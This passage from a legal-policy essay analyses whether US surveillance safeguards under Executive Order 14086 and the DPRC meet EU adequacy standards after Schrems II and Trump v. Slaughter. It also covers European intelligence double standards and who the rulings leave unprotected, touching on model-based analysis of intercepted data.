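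The lack of a required human check is harder to excuse. Secrecy doesn't prevent the United States from requiring a person to verify a model's finding before an agency uses it to refuse a visa or put someone on a watchlist. It had a partial rule of this kind until June 2026, when Trump rescinded the framework that barred AI from making the final decision on whether a person could enter the country. US officials have said that people will keep checking, but they can change that practice without telling Europe, and the CJEU looks for binding rules.

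The three rulings concerned traffic data or bookings, so none had to settle whether an agency has accessed the content of messages that only a model has read. *Schrems I* treats generalized access to the content of communications as violating the essence of privacy. If a model reads every intercepted email in a bulk database to answer one question, a European lawyer could argue that the agency has had that kind of access, even if analysts opened only three emails. Under *La Quadrature*, the agency could not easily reply that only those three count.

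The argument may not succeed. In *Schrems II*, the CJEU relied on proportionality, not the essence of the right to privacy, when it assessed American bulk collection. The Strasbourg court has allowed states to intercept content in bulk if they have enough safeguards. American lawyers could add that the order limits the use of bulk data to six purposes, so the access is not general. That point would probably depend on whether such broad purposes are enough of a limit.

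### The reaction to *Trump v. Slaughter*

The commercial side of the European Commission's decision depends on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices the promises that companies make when they join the framework. EU treaty law requires independent supervision of data protection. When the US Supreme Court held on 29 June 2026 that a President may remove FTC members without cause, noyb called for the European Commission to withdraw its decision in an orderly way. The group counted 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision.

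The next day, in noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), Schrems extended the argument to surveillance. He reasoned that if the US Constitution forbids Congress to create an independent executive body, a President cannot create one by internal order either, so the DPRC and PCLOB cannot be independent if the FTC cannot. He asked for a transition period so that companies would not suddenly lose their legal basis for transferring data, as they did after his two earlier victories.

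European regulators were more restrained. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a letter of 31 July, the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, noted that the Commission's decision explicitly relies on the old limits on removal. It asked the Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affects the framework, but did not ask it to withdraw the decision and did not mention the DPRC.

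Max Noll, writing in Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026), thinks the loss of the FTC's independence is serious because, under the GDPR, the Commission must check for an independent supervisor. He suggests that Trump could repair the damage with an executive order binding himself not to interfere in the FTC's work on European data. The FTC's independence would then depend on a presidential promise, as the surveillance safeguards do. Noll calls this arrangement precarious and sees little good faith on either side at present.

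The Commission responded at a privacy conference in November, where Louisa Klingvall, who heads the unit responsible, said the ruling was "chiefly related to the commercial side" of the framework and not to government access, Duball reports. She called the Commission's assessment "ongoing". Her American counterpart, Alex Greenstein, saw no practical effect, since the FTC can still enforce companies' promises and complaints reach it only after several other steps have failed.

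Klingvall's distinction describes *Slaughter* correctly, since the FTC has never had power over the NSA. But it is a weaker defense of the framework, because a single adequacy decision covers both commercial supervision and surveillance. If the CJEU found the commercial supervision inadequate, it could annul the whole decision without ruling on surveillance.

### The case that American protection is adequate

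Defenders of the order argue that it meets the test in *Schrems I*, which requires equivalent protection but lets a country choose how to provide it. They say the order responds to both faults the court found in *Schrems II*. Its limits on collection also apply to interception abroad, which the earlier arrangements barely covered, and the DPRC has the binding powers and protection against dismissal that the ombudsperson apparently lacked.

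Christakis, Propp and Swire, who suggested a mechanism of this kind before Biden adopted one, give the fullest defense of the DPRC in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*. They explain that the rules on standing kept most Europeans out of the ordinary federal courts. They write that nobody has proposed a law that would let every affected European sue there and also satisfy the EU. They compare the DPRC with bodies that European states use for the same purpose, including France's commission on intelligence techniques and Germany's G10 Commission.

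Christakis and colleagues then answer Schrems's reading of *Slaughter* with three arguments. The Supreme Court limited what Congress may impose on a President, and a President who restricts himself loses nothing the Constitution guarantees him. The majority also left open whether judges outside the ordinary courts may have protected terms. And it kept older rulings that allow such protection for "inferior officers", lower-ranking officials with narrow duties, which could describe judges whom the Attorney General appoints.

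They also deny that the DPRC's independence depends on the executive's goodwill. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a Justice Department regulation protecting the Watergate special prosecutor bound the executive for as long as it remained in force. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the Court had already barred an Attorney General from dictating an immigration board's decisions when his own regulations gave the board discretion. A similar regulation protects the DPRC, and the government could repeal it only publicly and with stated reasons.

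The General Court noted that the Commission may amend or repeal its decision whenever American protection weakens, according to Agence Europe's *General Court dismisses action seeking annulment of transatlantic framework*. Christakis and colleagues point out that the surveillance safeguards would remain in place if the decision fell on commercial grounds. Companies could keep using standard contractual clauses, and Europeans could still complain, because the Attorney General designates qualifying states in a separate act.

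This is a good answer to the claim that *Slaughter* has already abolished the DPRC's independence, since eight of the nine justices avoided saying anything that would do so. It is a weaker answer to the worry that the protection will not last. The government must repeal a regulation by the same procedure that created it, but that rule offers little protection here because the Justice Department issued this regulation within days of Biden's order, without first consulting the public. A President can also revoke the order itself with a signature.

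The defense also covers the rules more than their results. *Schrems I* requires equivalence to be effective in practice, and the public evidence of practice is one complaint and a board without a quorum. Christakis and colleagues count the EDPB's 2023 opinion in the framework's favor, but that opinion raised concerns as well as welcoming the new safeguards. One concern was the lack of independent approval for bulk collection. The defense does not cover automated analysis either, which nobody has yet raised before the EU's judges as an objection to American intelligence.

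### Europe's own intelligence services

Defenders of the American system have also long argued, and are partly right, that the CJEU holds the United States to a standard that European intelligence services do not have to meet. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. The CJEU has held that EU law still applies when a state makes phone or internet companies keep, hand over or analyze their customers' data. But when an intelligence service taps a cable itself, the Charter generally does not apply, and only the national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights limit what it does.

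The charge of unfairness is weaker for Section 702 than for Executive Order 12333. Under Section 702, the government orders companies to hand over messages. A French agency that did the same in Paris would have to satisfy the Charter, so it is fair to ask this of the NSA. Interception abroad under Executive Order 12333 is much more like the cable tapping that European services carry out beyond the Charter's reach, yet the CJEU measured it against the Charter in *Schrems II*. The court can reply that it was concerned with European companies, which must not send data to a place where it loses protection. That explains the court's jurisdiction but doesn't remove the unfairness, since the same data might pass through a French tap on its way to the American one.

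The standard has also loosened in places where the Charter does apply. In *La Quadrature*, the CJEU ruled that countries may not generally make companies retain everyone's traffic data, but it allowed an exception for serious threats to national security (*The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation*, 2020). *Bulk data interception retention judgments of the CJEU*, a commentary published by the civil liberties group Statewatch, calls the judgment "a complex victory for the law enforcement community".

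The exception may grow. The CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) summarizes Advocate General Maciej Szpunar's opinion of 3 September 2026 on a Belgian law. He would let states require the general retention of traffic and location data, even without a national emergency, if companies kept the categories in "watertight" separation so that nobody could combine them into a picture of a person's life. He thought the Belgian law failed this test. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

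Berthélémy and Lund (2026), who work for digital rights groups, see it as an invitation to mass retention across the EU in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet*. Their account of Belgium shows how far a state can stretch a court's conditions. After the CJEU's case law brought down two earlier Belgian laws, the government adopted retention "targeted" at particular areas, under criteria that cover almost the entire country.

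Szpunar's condition would still seriously hinder the kind of analysis that language models make easy, because their value to an agency lies largely in combining records such as a phone log, a location and a purchase. Executive Order 14086 contains no similar condition.

The complaint about double standards would not help the United States much in court, because the test compares American protection with what EU law guarantees, not with what European intelligence agencies do. But if the CJEU lets member states retain and analyze more data, the level of protection that the United States has to match also falls.

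### Whom the rulings leave out

EU law protects people whose data a company sends out of the EU, whatever their nationality. It covers Lena, a Serbian in Vienna, as fully as Jonas. It can also cover some of Ana's data. If Jonas's employer keeps its supplier records with an American cloud company, Ana's name and orders leave Germany under EU rules. But her emails travel from São Paulo to her US provider without any company exporting them from the EU, so no European court has reason to consider them.

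These rulings do not protect Europeans, either, if no company sends their data to the United States. They therefore do not cover Lena's email to her friend in Cairo, and neither does the complaints process.

The CJEU's rules on screening also treat insiders better. According to *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), which announced the *Ligue des droits humains* ruling, a state may not screen passengers on flights within the EU unless it faces a genuine terrorist threat. Systematic screening continues on flights from outside, as the digital rights network EDRi complained in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022). If Ana flies to Berlin to meet Jonas, software will check her booking even if nobody suspects her of anything. She would at least have the right to have a person check any match, a right the American order does not give her.

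Brazil could try to do for Ana what the CJEU has done for Jonas. Its data protection law also restricts exports of personal data to countries that protect it inadequately, so a Brazilian court could in principle ask the same questions about Section 702. But Washington might not respond. It rewrote its rules for Europe because thousands of American companies depended on European data, and a Brazilian threat to block data transfers would put less pressure on it.
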